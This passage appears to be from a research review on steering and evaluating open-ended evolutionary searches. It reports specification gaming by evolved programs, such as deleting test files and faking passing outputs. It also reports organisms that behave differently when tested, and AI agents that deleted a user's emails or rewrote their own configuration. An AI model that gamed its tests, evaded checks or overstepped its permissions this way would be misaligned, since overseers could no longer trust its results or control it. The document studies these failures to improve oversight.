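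But the people judging the outcome of evolution are products of it, so it isn't surprising that they approve of human values. The designer of an open-ended system would be in the position of evolution, whose objective humans stopped serving. Nothing in that objective indicated what they would serve instead. The human case also doesn't show that other agents would turn to anything worthwhile. Ecoffet and colleagues cite the *orthogonality thesis*, the view that an agent can be extremely capable and still pursue a trivial goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. They leave open whether agents from another search would care about people, and suggest studying how human morality evolved and how easily it might not have.

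### Finding good designs without testing catastrophic ones

Ecoffet and colleagues use the term *selective discovery* for finding good designs without ever evaluating a catastrophic one, and propose two tests of whether an algorithm can do it.

One test uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best design in each cell of a grid. People give it one list of cells to fill with excellent designs and another list where no high-scoring design should appear. If each cell held pictures of one kind of animal, the task might be to produce convincing dogs and cats but never a convincing snake. The algorithm is allowed to choose which pictures become parents, so it could avoid snakes by not breeding from lizards. The other, simpler test requires a search to discover as many new ways of driving a robot as possible without evaluating any that crash into a wall.

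Both tests require the algorithm to recognise a dangerous design before running it, and in a long search even a low error rate can let one through. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is dangerous and a screening program catches 99% of these before they run. Among 100,000 candidates, 100 are dangerous, and on average one gets through. The chance that at least one gets through is 63%. To bring that chance below 1%, the screen must miss no more than about one dangerous design in 10,000. A screen that relies on resemblance to earlier designs will also tend to do worst on unfamiliar ones, which an open-ended search is meant to produce.

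Avoiding whole regions of the design space also has a drawback, because it can remove designs that would later lead to better ones. In the walking-robot example, banning tall, light robots because they might topple onto someone would have removed the ancestor of the fastest robot.

Running an open-ended search on real machines is usually too expensive, so Ecoffet and colleagues expect many of the near-term risks to come from designs that work in the simulator and fail outside it. They suggest rehearsing the move to real machines cheaply, by running the search in a rough simulator and then testing the results in a more accurate one.

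### Why direction remains an open problem

Hughes and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to direct an open-ended system effectively towards a goal while keeping it open-ended. People can correct an ordinary trained agent by changing its objective, but open-ended systems often have no well-defined objective to change. Their outputs also become less predictable by design, which makes it hard to know what correction they will need. In a field as broad as mathematics, such a system might spend its time on obscure theorems. Hughes and colleagues want future systems to alert people to unexpected and possibly important results, since nobody can look through everything the systems produce.

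How hard it is to steer an open-ended search depends on the task. AlphaGo counts as open-ended, but it was easy to steer because the rules of Go define winning exactly. A search for interesting theorems is harder to steer because no comparable rule defines which theorems are interesting.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argue that open-ended agents need dedicated safety research before large-scale deployment. In their view, unpredictability follows from the definition of open-endedness itself, so a safety assessment made today covers later outputs less and less well. They write R_t(A) for the expected harm of output A as judged at time t, and call A acceptably safe if this is at most some threshold ε. Certification fails if an early output passes and a later one does not:

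R_t(A_early) ≤ ε, but R_t(A_late) > ε.

This is a good argument for repeating the assessment, but a weaker one for the claim that harm is unforeseeable. Open-ended outputs must also be learnable, so an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting them. And a surprising output can be harmless. A search for multiplication circuits may produce layouts that no engineer would expect, but none of them can do much damage inside a simulator. Sheth and colleagues also describe open-ended systems as having no fixed objective, but the definition they adopt from Hughes and colleagues includes AlphaGo, which had one.

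Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the tension between creativity and control with two imaginary societies. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, including better ways to make weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what they study and share, and progress suffers. Sheth and colleagues extend this tension to a trilemma between safety, speed and novelty, claiming that improving any two must worsen the third. They offer no proof or measurement of this, and it seems too strong. A system that wastes much of its time on dangerous designs could become both faster and safer if its generator produced fewer of them, without losing any novelty that people wanted.

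Most of the constraints that Sheth and colleagues recommend act on something other than the objective. They suggest keeping exploration close to behaviour known to be safe, limiting how much one design may differ from the last, and confining the system to a sandbox.

Rohin Shah, who reviewed the argument of Ecoffet and colleagues in the Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #115*, doubts that open-ended search needs its own safety agenda. He expects the work to be much like that on agents trained by reinforcement learning, differing in difficulty but not in kind. His favorite proposal is to study how the environment shapes what a search produces, such as which environments lead to cautious agents. A maze experiment from 2011 shows how much the environment can matter.

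### Rewarding novelty in a maze

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) compared a search that rewards progress towards a goal with one that ignores the goal. They evolved small neural networks to drive a simulated robot through a maze. The robot sensed the distance to walls in six directions and the rough direction of the goal. The generator was NEAT, an algorithm that starts with simple networks and gradually adds connections.

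One version of the search rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal. A second version, *novelty search*, rewarded them for finishing where few others had finished. A third scored them at random. The versions were otherwise identical, and each run could test up to 250,000 robots.

The novelty score of a robot x is its average distance to the k most similar robots among the current population and an archive of earlier ones:

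ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)].

Here μ₁ to μₖ are those nearest robots, and dist is the squared distance between two finishing points. If k is 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 units from its neighbours in a crowded corner scores (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7, while one that stops 10, 12 and 14 units from its neighbours in an empty corridor scores about 147. The search will breed from the second robot even if it stopped further from the goal than the first.

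Lehman and Stanley counted a run as successful if a robot finished within five units of the goal.

| What the search rewarded | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze with two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress towards the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not tested |

The hard maze has dead ends that come close to the goal, while the correct route first leads away from it. A robot at the end of a dead end outscores one that has started along the correct route, so a search that rewards progress toward the goal keeps the wrong robot. Novelty search soon exhausts the dead ends and explores elsewhere. Even in the medium maze, where both methods always succeeded, novelty search needed 18,274 robots on average, while the search that rewarded progress needed 56,334.

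The random version shows how often the generator solves each maze without guidance. In the medium maze, it succeeded in about half the runs, and rewarding progress raised this to all of them. In the hard maze, rewarding progress made no difference. The objective still correctly identified which robot to accept, and Lehman and Stanley used it to decide when novelty search had finished, but it was a poor guide to which robots to breed from.

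People still steered the novelty search by deciding what counted as different. Their definition didn't have to be precise. Lehman and Stanley divided the maze into grids of 24 different sizes and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. Only 4 of 960 runs failed to solve the hard maze within 500,000 tries. But when they defined behaviour solely by distance from the goal, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. That definition treats a robot in a dead end the same as one on the right path if both are equally far from the goal, so the search may never build on the useful one.

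Removing two outer walls hurt novelty search's performance even more. Robots could now score as novel by wandering in a slightly different direction through the empty space outside, without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search had worked so well partly because the walls limited what a robot could do.

A second experiment used a two-legged robot that had 15 simulated seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that travelled 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for a search that rewarded distance. The best robot from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, and the best from the distance search travelled 6.8 metres. More than 40% of the runs that rewarded distance got stuck with robots that took fewer than four steps. The first controllers to produce a useful rhythm tend to make the robot fall over, so a search that rewards only distance discards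 them.

Lehman and Stanley warn that novelty search is not always better. It does not refine a solution once it has found one, so they suggest using an ordinary search to tune its best results. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, they conclude more generally that the more ambitious a goal is, the less a measure of progress helps a search reach it. Neither experiment included anything dangerous. Novelty search rewards a robot equally for being the first to reach a dangerous place or a useful one, so its success in mazes is not evidence that it is safe.

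People can also do the selecting themselves. On the website Picbreeder, visitors breed pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they find interesting, and one line of descent led to a convincing skull. Kenneth Stanley reports that when a search instead rewarded resemblance to target pictures, the typical results after 30,000 generations were terrible. The skull's ancestors did not look like skulls. Visitors kept them for other reasons, but a search for resemblance would have discarded them, and a more accurate measure of resemblance would have made this problem worse.

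In 2014, Woolley and Stanley combined human choice with novelty search. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, the human input made the search more efficient, but whether it can also make the products safer has not been tested. To save human attention, Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a model of human preferences to do most of the choosing, but the model's output would be another score that a search might exploit.

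### How far chance and history decide the outcome

If repeated runs of a search with the same objective usually produce the same design, anyone who has seen a few runs can predict the next one. A repeatable search can still be a bad one, since it may find the same exploit every time. But if the designs vary widely, something other than the objective is determining them.

Taylor and Hallam, in *Replaying the Tape* (1998), measured this in Cosmos, a simulated world of self-copying programs similar to Tierra. They ran it 19 times with the same starting programs and rules, changing only the random seed. The world had room for 800 programs, which had to collect energy to keep running.

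In every run, the population grew quickly to the limit and then stayed between about 700 and 800. Programs also tended to die at similar ages across runs. Other features varied, including the length of the programs and the number of different kinds alive at once. Taylor and Hallam compared every pair of runs at ten points in time and estimated that each run differed significantly from a third to a half of the others.

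The differences between runs came largely from small leads that built up over time. When Taylor and Hallam compared how much the runs changed from one point to the next, almost all the significant differences disappeared. Their estimate is also rough, because the test treats the ten points as independent even though a run that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. Under a much stricter version of the test, a run still differed from about six others on average in its number of kinds, but from none in program length.

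Based on these results, Taylor and Hallam recommend, as a rule of thumb, nine runs before deciding what a system typically does. If a repeat run has at most a two-thirds chance of resembling the original, the chance that n repeats all resemble it is at most (2/3)ⁿ, which falls below 5% at eight repeats. The two-thirds figure comes from Cosmos and may be quite different in other systems, but a single run is weak evidence in any system that accumulates chance differences.

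All 19 runs used the same programming language, so they cannot show how much the design space contributes. A comparison with Tierra gives a hint. Tierra's parasites lived by running other programs' code, but Cosmos does not let one program read another's. Cosmos programs could send messages, but in these runs they never evolved to do so, and they interacted much less than Tierra's. Taylor and Hallam (1997), in *Studying Evolution with Self-Replicating Computer Programs*, had already found that Cosmos behaved somewhat differently from Tierra, and took this as a sign that such systems are sensitive to the details of the language. Programs in both systems succeeded by surviving and copying themselves. The restriction on reading code prevented Tierra's kind of parasitism without changing that incentive. The two systems differ in other ways too, so the comparison cannot measure the size of the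 effect.

In *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution* (2004), Wagenaar and Adami studied the effect of changing the objective. They took populations of digital organisms adapted to one environment, copied each population several times, and let the copies evolve in a new environment. An invented example shows how this separates the three influences in the title. Suppose population A starts with a score of 10 in the new environment and population B with 20. A's copies end at 28, 30 and 32, and B's at 38, 40 and 42. The average rise of 20 is due to adaptation, the remaining gap of 10 between the averages for A and B is due to history, and the spread among copies of the same population is due to chance.

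Adaptation mattered most when the old and new environments were very different. When they were similar, the populations adapted more slowly and history mattered more. For a design team, this suggests that a small correction to the objective may leave much of the old objective's influence in place, and that starting again from new designs may sometimes be safer than continuing with the old ones. Whether the environments were similar or very different, the populations quickly lost the ability to perform computations, so a useful trait that evolved under one objective may not last under the next.

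*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews similar experiments with bacteria. In the best-known case, 12 initially identical populations of *E. coli* evolved under the same conditions for more than 65,000 generations, and only one evolved the ability to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen. When researchers restarted that population from earlier stages, they found that the ability depended on particular prior mutations.

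Such surprises are the exception. Blount and colleagues find that overall fitness is often repeatable, but the traits behind it vary more, and the genes vary more still. Populations that do equally well in their home environment also tend to differ more when tested in another. If design systems behave the same way, the objective mostly determines a design's score, while chance has more influence on how the design achieves that score and how it behaves under conditions that weren't scored. Two winning designs with equal scores would then each need their own held-out evaluation.

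Cosmos is tiny compared with any of this. Taylor and Hallam caution that it probably reveals little about biological evolution, and that chance may play a different role in systems where programs interact more.

### Foxes, toads and bees

Species that live in similar conditions often independently evolve similar features, a pattern called *convergent evolution*. This suggests that selection can lead to predictable results even in an open-ended process, but convergence tends to be stronger among close relatives. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a distantly related lemur, both dig grubs out of dead wood. Woodpeckers use their beaks and the aye-aye uses its fingers because, as Blount and colleagues explain, each evolved through changes to the body it inherited.

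Breeders have steered evolution much more directly. In 1959, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Novosibirsk for tameness alone. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the method. An experimenter offers each pup food while trying to stroke it, repeats the test every month, and grades the fox when it reaches maturity. The experimenters typically let no more than 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females breed each year.

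Trut's highest grade, "elite", is for foxes that whimper for attention and lick people's hands as dogs do. Elite foxes made up 2% of the sixth generation, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. By Trut's count, the share reached 18% in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth and 70 to 80% after 30 to 35 generations.

Breeders use a simple equation to predict such gains:

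R = h² × S.

S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, h² is the share of the variation that parents pass on to their offspring, and R is the gain in the next generation. Trut reports that genes account for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes react to people. If all of that passes on in a simple way, parents who score 10 points above average will have offspring 3.5 points above it. If none of it does, even the strictest selection produces no gain. Similarly, the objective in a design system can only select among differences that the generator produces.

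The fast results with foxes also reflect the starting stock, not only the objective. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced the animals to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century and the foxes were already unusually friendly. When Belyaev tried the same thing with wild river otters, few bred successfully in captivity, and he gave up.

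Some of the tame foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails or white patches, although nobody had selected for these traits. White patches occurred in 12% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected ones. Belyaev thought that selecting for tameness caused these traits by changing the foxes' hormones and development. Lord and colleagues reply that most of the traits had already appeared on the Canadian farms, and that chance could explain why some became more common in such a small population. On either explanation, selecting for tameness did not give people control over the other traits that came with it.

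The fox experiment is good evidence that selection can steer a living population, but the breeders controlled far more than a score. They picked every pair of parents, avoided inbreeding and kept the animals in cages. They also tested about 45,000 foxes by hand over 40 years, whereas an AlphaEvolve run can produce more than twice as many candidates in a week.

Ecoffet and colleagues contrast the foxes with two interventions that went badly wrong. People released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, and the toads caused great ecological damage without solving the pest problem. The "killer bees" of the Americas resulted from an attempt to increase honey production. Both goals were as clear as the fox breeders' goal, but the breeders could choose the parents of every generation, while nobody could choose which toads bred after their release. Both cases are famous because they failed, so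 we can't use them to estimate how often such interventions fail.

### Searches driven by language models

The mutations in these experiments do not depend on what anyone wants. A language model, by contrast, draws on an enormous amount of human writing when it proposes a change. Hughes and colleagues expect this to help with steering, because the model can suggest changes that make sense to people and judge which results people would find interesting. The outcome would then depend more on the generator. The same knowledge could also make a model better at finding ways to cheat an evaluator, a danger that a maze robot with no access to its scoring code cannot pose.

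Sheth and colleagues' evidence for current systems consists of reported incidents. An agent built with OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on a user's behalf, started deleting the user's emails. It had been told to ask first, but the instruction was lost when the software condensed a long history to save memory, and the user could not stop the agent remotely. Another OpenClaw agent reportedly set up a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. These incidents show why a control should not depend on text that the system can lose or rewrite, but neither involved an open-ended search for designs, and we can't tell from them how often such failures happen.

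Ecoffet and colleagues propose an experiment that could measure steering directly. Researchers would run a search for a while, save its state, and continue from there several times with different random seeds to see how far the results diverge. When a language model generates the designs, they could also change the model in some copies and the objective in others. If changing the model altered the designs more than changing the objective did, people who controlled only the objective would not control the stronger influence. In 2026, Sheth and colleagues still listed safety benchmarks for open-ended systems among the things researchers need to develop.

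## Case reports from evolutionary computation

Researchers who run evolutionary searches have long told each other stories about programs that reached high scores in absurd ways. Few of these stories were published, because papers usually report only the final, successful experiment. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018; published in *Artificial Life* in 2020) collects these stories. Many also describe how the researchers responded, so they are evidence about repairs as well as failures.

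### What a collection of stories can prove

The organisers asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32, covering work by more than 50 researchers. The contributors became co-authors, so most of the accounts come from people who were there. Lehman and colleagues sorted the stories into four categories: scores that did not measure what the researchers wanted, bugs in simulators or hardware that the search exploited, valid designs that exceeded expectations, and results that resembled something in biology.

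The collection cannot show how often these surprises happen. The organisers asked for surprises and picked what they call the "greatest hits", and nobody counted the experiments that went as planned. The 90 submissions could have come from 900 experiments or from 90,000, which would put the rate of surprises worth submitting at one in 10 or one in 1,000. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common, but they also suggest surveying researchers to measure how common.

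A single story can still refute a general claim. If one search for fast walkers produces a creature that falls over, rewarding speed does not guarantee walking. The stories also show how such failures happen, including in the work of experienced researchers whose scores looked sensible.

### Scores that rewarded the wrong thing

The video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) shows simulated creatures made of blocks that swim, jump and compete. Karl Sims evolved them in populations of several hundred. For movement on land, the score was a creature's average speed over ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, the first attempts produced tall, stiff creatures that fell over. Some added a somersault to travel further.

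A tall tower can score well by falling over. If it is rigid and topples without its foot slipping, its middle moves sideways by half its height, so a 20-metre tower would average roughly 1 metre per second over the ten seconds without moving a joint. A slightly taller tower would score slightly better, so the search could reach this design in small steps, whereas a partly evolved leg may not help at all.

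Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle under gravity before scoring began, so a tower would already be lying on the ground. In a related contest, where two creatures competed for a cube, Sims also made taller creatures start further back.

Peter Krcah had less success evolving creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Typical creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some runs produced a tall tower that never moved. He then scored the height above the ground reached by the block that started lowest. A motionless tower scores nothing on this measure, but some very tall creatures improved their scores almost tenfold. They had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The collection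 contains no mention of a third score.

Both tricks depended on height. A height limit would have made them less effective even if no one had foreseen them, but it would not have removed them. With a maximum height of 15 cm, a somersault could still lift the foot by about 15 cm, roughly twice as far as a real jump of 7 cm.

Some scores failed because they left out something every expert takes for granted. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved an optical system twice as good as two kinds of design that an earlier search had identified as probably the best possible. It met all the formal requirements, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Presumably nobody had thought to specify a maximum thickness.

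William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scoring each one with the physicists' own well-tested energy model. The search put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected the model, the next results broke a different law of physics, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Marc Schoenauer's team tried to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of explosions. The team was delighted with the search's very high scores until an expert looked at the layouts and saw chaotic heaps of rock that nobody with experience of seismic data would accept.

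### GenProg and its tests

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it and scoring each changed program by the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list counts as sorted.

In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the files, and the test gave full marks when there was nothing to compare, so the other programs in the population got full marks too. In a third project, the score limited how much processor time a program could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever,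 which takes no processor time.

Lehman and colleagues report that, in all these cases, changing the score or forbidding certain behaviours eventually led to properly repaired programs. This is encouraging for researchers who can inspect the results and try again. But forbidding a behaviour restricts the designs rather than changing the objective, and Lehman and colleagues do not specify which method worked in which case.

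A better score is enough to stop programs from succeeding by returning an empty list, because the tests can also check that the output contains the same numbers as the input. File deletion is harder to deal with through the score. If the test fails any program whose comparison file is missing, deleting files no longer raises a program's score, but a single program that does it by chance still ruins the scores of working programs tested after it. Blocking the programs' access to the files prevents both the false scores and the harm to other programs' scores.

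### Organisms that behaved differently under test

Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and run faster if they also perform certain computing tasks. He wanted to study how populations cope with frequent mutations. To keep faster copying from confusing the results, he set out to remove every mutant that copied itself faster than its parent, which took him three attempts.

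1. **A fixed test.** Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. It deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They seemed not to copy themselves at all under test, but copied quickly everywhere else.
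2. **A randomised test.** Ofria made the test inputs vary in the same way as those in the normal environment, so that nothing gave the test away. This helped, but copying rates kept rising. The organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test, and could then benefit from the task afterwards.
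3. **Tracking each lineage.** Ofria finally recorded copying rates along each line of descent and removed, as the system ran, any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This worked.

A simplified calculation shows why the randomised test was not enough. Suppose an organism performs a task with probability p on each occasion, and the system deletes it if it does so during the test. It survives the test with probability 1 − p, and performs the task on a given later occasion with probability p. The chance of both is

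p × (1 − p).

With one test per mutant, this chance is p × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the organism performs the task. It is zero for organisms that always or never perform the task, and highest, at 25%, for those that perform it half the time. If the system tested every mutant ten times, the chance would be p × (1 − p)¹⁰. The most successful organisms would then perform the task about 9% of the time, and their chance would be 3.5%. More testing reduces the advantage of performing the task only some of the time, but never removes it.

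The failure of Ofria's randomised test is a problem for held-out evaluation, which also relies on unfamiliar inputs. The test failed because the organisms' behaviour varied from one occasion to the next. Tracking avoided the problem by measuring what organisms did in the environment where they lived. The organisms did not need to understand that they were being tested. The system deleted those that showed an improvement in the test, which left those that happened not to show one.

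The story differs slightly between versions. *The surprising creativity of digital evolution* (Ellefsen and Clune, 2015), an earlier magazine article with the same title, describes organisms that gave wrong answers to logic problems in the test. In the later version, the organisms stop copying themselves. The later version is probably more accurate because Ofria is a co-author, but researchers passed these stories on by word of mouth, so the details deserve some caution.

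### Bugs in simulators and games

Sims's swimming creatures exploited small errors in how the simulator calculated fast movement. Creatures that twitched small body parts gained speed as these errors accumulated. Some of his jumping creatures knocked two corners of their own bodies together, which triggered a bug that threw them into the air. Correcting the simulator stopped both exploits.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells and sank into the floor between time steps. The simulator then pushed them out, and the repeated pushes carried them along. To prevent this, the team increased the damping at the floor, adjusted the time step and raised the minimum size of a robot.

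In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. Almost perfect solutions appeared suspiciously early. They applied a force so large that the number no longer fitted in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no strain on the aircraft or the pilot, and designs that would have been disastrous on a real ship received top marks.

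Similar results have occurred in games. In the video game NERO, evolving robots wiggled up vertical walls by exploiting a bug in the game's software. A program playing the Atari game Q\*bert exploited two bugs, one of which raised the record score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. In a student competition for five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, one program won many games by playing extremely distant moves. The opposing programs ran out of memory and crashed when they tried to store a board large enough to include those moves.

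### What stopped the exploits

The tally below sorts the cases in the first two categories (misjudged scores and exploited bugs) by remedy. The sorting is this report's own, based on the case descriptions by Lehman and colleagues, who did not sort them this way. The tally counts each trick once, so one experiment can appear in several rows.

| What stopped the trick | Number | Cases |
|---|---|---|
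| A changed score or test | 5 | Sims's falling towers; Krcah's motionless towers; both tricks of Ofria's organisms; networks that exploited the order of food and poison |
| A corrected simulator | 4 | Sims's swimmers and jumpers; carbon atoms at one point; NERO's wall climbers |
| A corrected simulator and a limit on the designs | 1 | Cheney's soft robots |
| A changed score or a limit on the designs (the collection does not specify which) | 3 | GenProg's empty list, deleted files and sleeping programs |
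| No repair reported | 10 | Krcah's somersaults; the thick lens; the second carbon result; the rock layouts; the aircraft brakes; the distant moves; two Q\*bert bugs; two robot arms |

The networks in the first row were supposed to learn which objects were safe to eat. Food and poison always alternated, so the networks ignored the objects and switched between eating and not eating. The researchers fixed this by presenting the objects in random order.

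In 9 of the 13 cases with a known repair, people corrected the score, the test or the simulator and left the designs free. In no case did a limit on the designs clearly fix the problem by itself. This favours control through the evaluator more than one might expect from a list of bizarre failures. But the researchers in this collection wanted their searches to be free, so they had reason to prefer that kind of repair. The ten problems in the last row were not necessarily impossible to fix. Feldt's overflow would be easy to correct, and researchers who use an old Atari game as a benchmark have little reason to repair it.

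The two robot arm cases fit the table badly because both arms did the task that the score measured. In one case, the researchers had disabled the gripper so it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push a box around clumsily. MAP-Elites found ways for the arm to strike the box so that the box forced the fingers apart and became wedged between them. The restriction applied to the gripper's motor, but the fingers could still be moved, so a limit on designs can have loopholes too. In the other case, a bug had switched off the arm's main motor, but the arm still reached its targets by whipping its elbow round until the whole robot turned.

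The repairs also required more than an objective, because someone had to notice the problem first. Krcah watched the somersaulting creatures, and an expert studied the rock layouts. Sometimes the scores were suspicious because they were too good too soon, as with the aircraft brakes, but the team that got the rock layouts was pleased with its scores and suspected nothing. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look at their simulated designs regularly and to search for loopholes as an adversary would, which goes beyond setting an objective and waiting for the highest score.

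### Traits that nobody scored

Even a correct score does not determine everything that a search selects for. In early experiments that evolved computer programs, the programs filled up with code that did nothing and kept growing until the search became very slow. Researchers eventually worked out that this inactive code protected programs from harmful changes. Most random changes to a working program damage it, but a change to inactive code is harmless. Programs with more inactive code scored no better than others, but more of their offspring survived intact, so the inactive code spread.

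The same padding slowed further progress, because changes that might have improved the programs now mostly hit useless code. Other researchers let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rates, hoping they would improve faster, but the organisms evolved to stop mutating. This protected them in the short run but kept them from adapting over time.

The generator can also leave traces in the designs. Some of Krcah's swimming creatures had a small fin on their backs that seemed to have no purpose. The fin had started as a large block that later got in the way. Because his program could change body parts but never remove them, mutations had shrunk the block to the smallest permitted size and moved it to where it did the least harm.

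### Unexpected designs that were worth having

In other cases, the same freedom led to good designs. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after an injury. They used MAP-Elites to build an archive of many gaits in simulation, so that a damaged robot could find a working one in under two minutes. The archive was a grid that sorted gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The team assumed that the cell for gaits in which no foot touched the ground would stay empty, but the search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

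This gait satisfies the wording of the rule, just as Sims's falling towers did. It is a success because the team wanted variety, and a robot with broken feet may need a way to move without them. A requirement to stay upright would have seemed reasonable, but it would have excluded this gait.

Babak Hodjat's team had a result that looked even more like cheating. They evolved a set of rules for a multiplexer, a device that forwards one of several input signals, and the system found a solution that seemed to have too few rules to work. The team expected to find a bug in the score, but when they tested the solution on every possible input, every answer was correct. The order in which the software evaluated the rules supplied part of the logic, so the solution was correct in that software but would presumably fail in software that used a different order.

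Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved simple two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. A well-known hand-designed solution steers smoothly by connecting each light sensor to the opposite wheel. Many of the evolved robots spun their way to the light instead. Spinning looked inefficient, but it kept working at higher speeds and was less affected by differences between robots, and the robots that spun got stuck in corners less often.

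Watson and Ficici traced the result to the design space. A very large share of the possible settings made a robot spin, while the standard solution needed a delicate balance and so took up only a tiny part of the space. The objective specified only that robots reach the light, and how they reached it depended a good deal on which solutions were easy to find.

Peter Bentley evolved tables after professional designers told him it was impossible. His program scored each design separately on features such as a flat top, stability under a load and low weight. The search produced several workable kinds of table, including one with four legs and one with a small, heavy base. One of the designs was built and stayed in use for nearly two decades. Tables are a favourable case for controlling only the objective, because a few measurements capture most of what people want from a table and anyone can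 see whether the result is one.

### Thompson's circuit

In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit on a real chip rather than in a simulator (*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, 1997). The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections users can change with software. The search configured a 10-by-10 corner of the grid by varying a string of 1,800 bits.

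The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, ideally by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson provided none and allowed no parts outside the chip. Each cell reacts within about 5 billionths of a second, and one cycle of the lower tone lasts about 200,000 times as long. Many people thought it couldn't be done.

The score was the difference between the circuit's average outputs for the two tones, measured over ten half-second bursts in random order. Thompson needed several attempts to arrive at it. An earlier version, which checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, had failed because it gave no credit for small improvements. He also had to correct the new score so that circuits that copied their input to their output earned nothing, because the search otherwise got stuck on them.

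With 50 circuits per generation and five seconds per test, the run took two to three weeks. The best circuit in the random first generation produced a constant 5 volts regardless of its input. By about generation 4,100 the output looked perfect, and Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final result.

No setting could damage this chip, because its internal connections ran in only one direction and so could never join two outputs. Thompson could therefore let the search try any setting without checking it first. This protection came from the chip's design, and no score could have provided it.

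Thompson then held cells at constant values and checked whether the output changed, to find out which ones the circuit used. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit worse. They probably influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. A human designer avoids such effects to keep a circuit understandable, but the score did not penalise them.

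Thompson later explained how most of the circuit works, but not how it measures time. The circuit becomes completely inactive during each input pulse, yet within 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ends, its output correctly reflects the pulse's length. This partial understanding was still useful because it showed that each pulse resets the whole circuit to the same logical state, so the circuit is very unlikely to fail suddenly after a long period of normal operation.

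The circuit met its objective, but it depended on conditions that were not part of the objective. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C to which it had been exposed during the search. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker. Lehman and colleagues make the circuit sound more fragile than this in their retelling, where it works only at the specific temperature of the laboratory.

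Moving the circuit to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%. Another circuit from the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new location, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on a different chip of the same model. Such chips are never quite identical. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) loaded the same hand-made oscillator onto four modern chips of one model and measured frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%.

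As a remedy, Thompson proposed changing the evaluator and leaving the designs unconstrained. He planned to test every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and to reward circuits that worked on all of them. He later built a controlled test environment for this, called the Evolvatron. The Evolvatron can only cover conditions that someone has thought to vary. According to Whitley and colleagues, evolved circuits have also come to depend on other conditions, including humidity and nearby FM radio stations.

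## Measured tests of AI coding agents given a fixed score

Stories about evolutionary searches that went wrong can't show how often a fixed score fails, because nobody counted the searches that went as planned. Researchers who study AI coding agents can measure how often it fails. They give an agent a programming task and a set of tests, let it work until its budget runs out, and then run the finished program on tests the agent has never seen. If the program does well on the visible tests and badly on the hidden ones, its visible score overstates what it can do.

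A coding agent is a language model connected to tools for editing files and running programs. In these studies, the agent usually works in a generate-and-score loop. The visible tests are the objective, and the hidden tests are held out for evaluation.

### SpecBench

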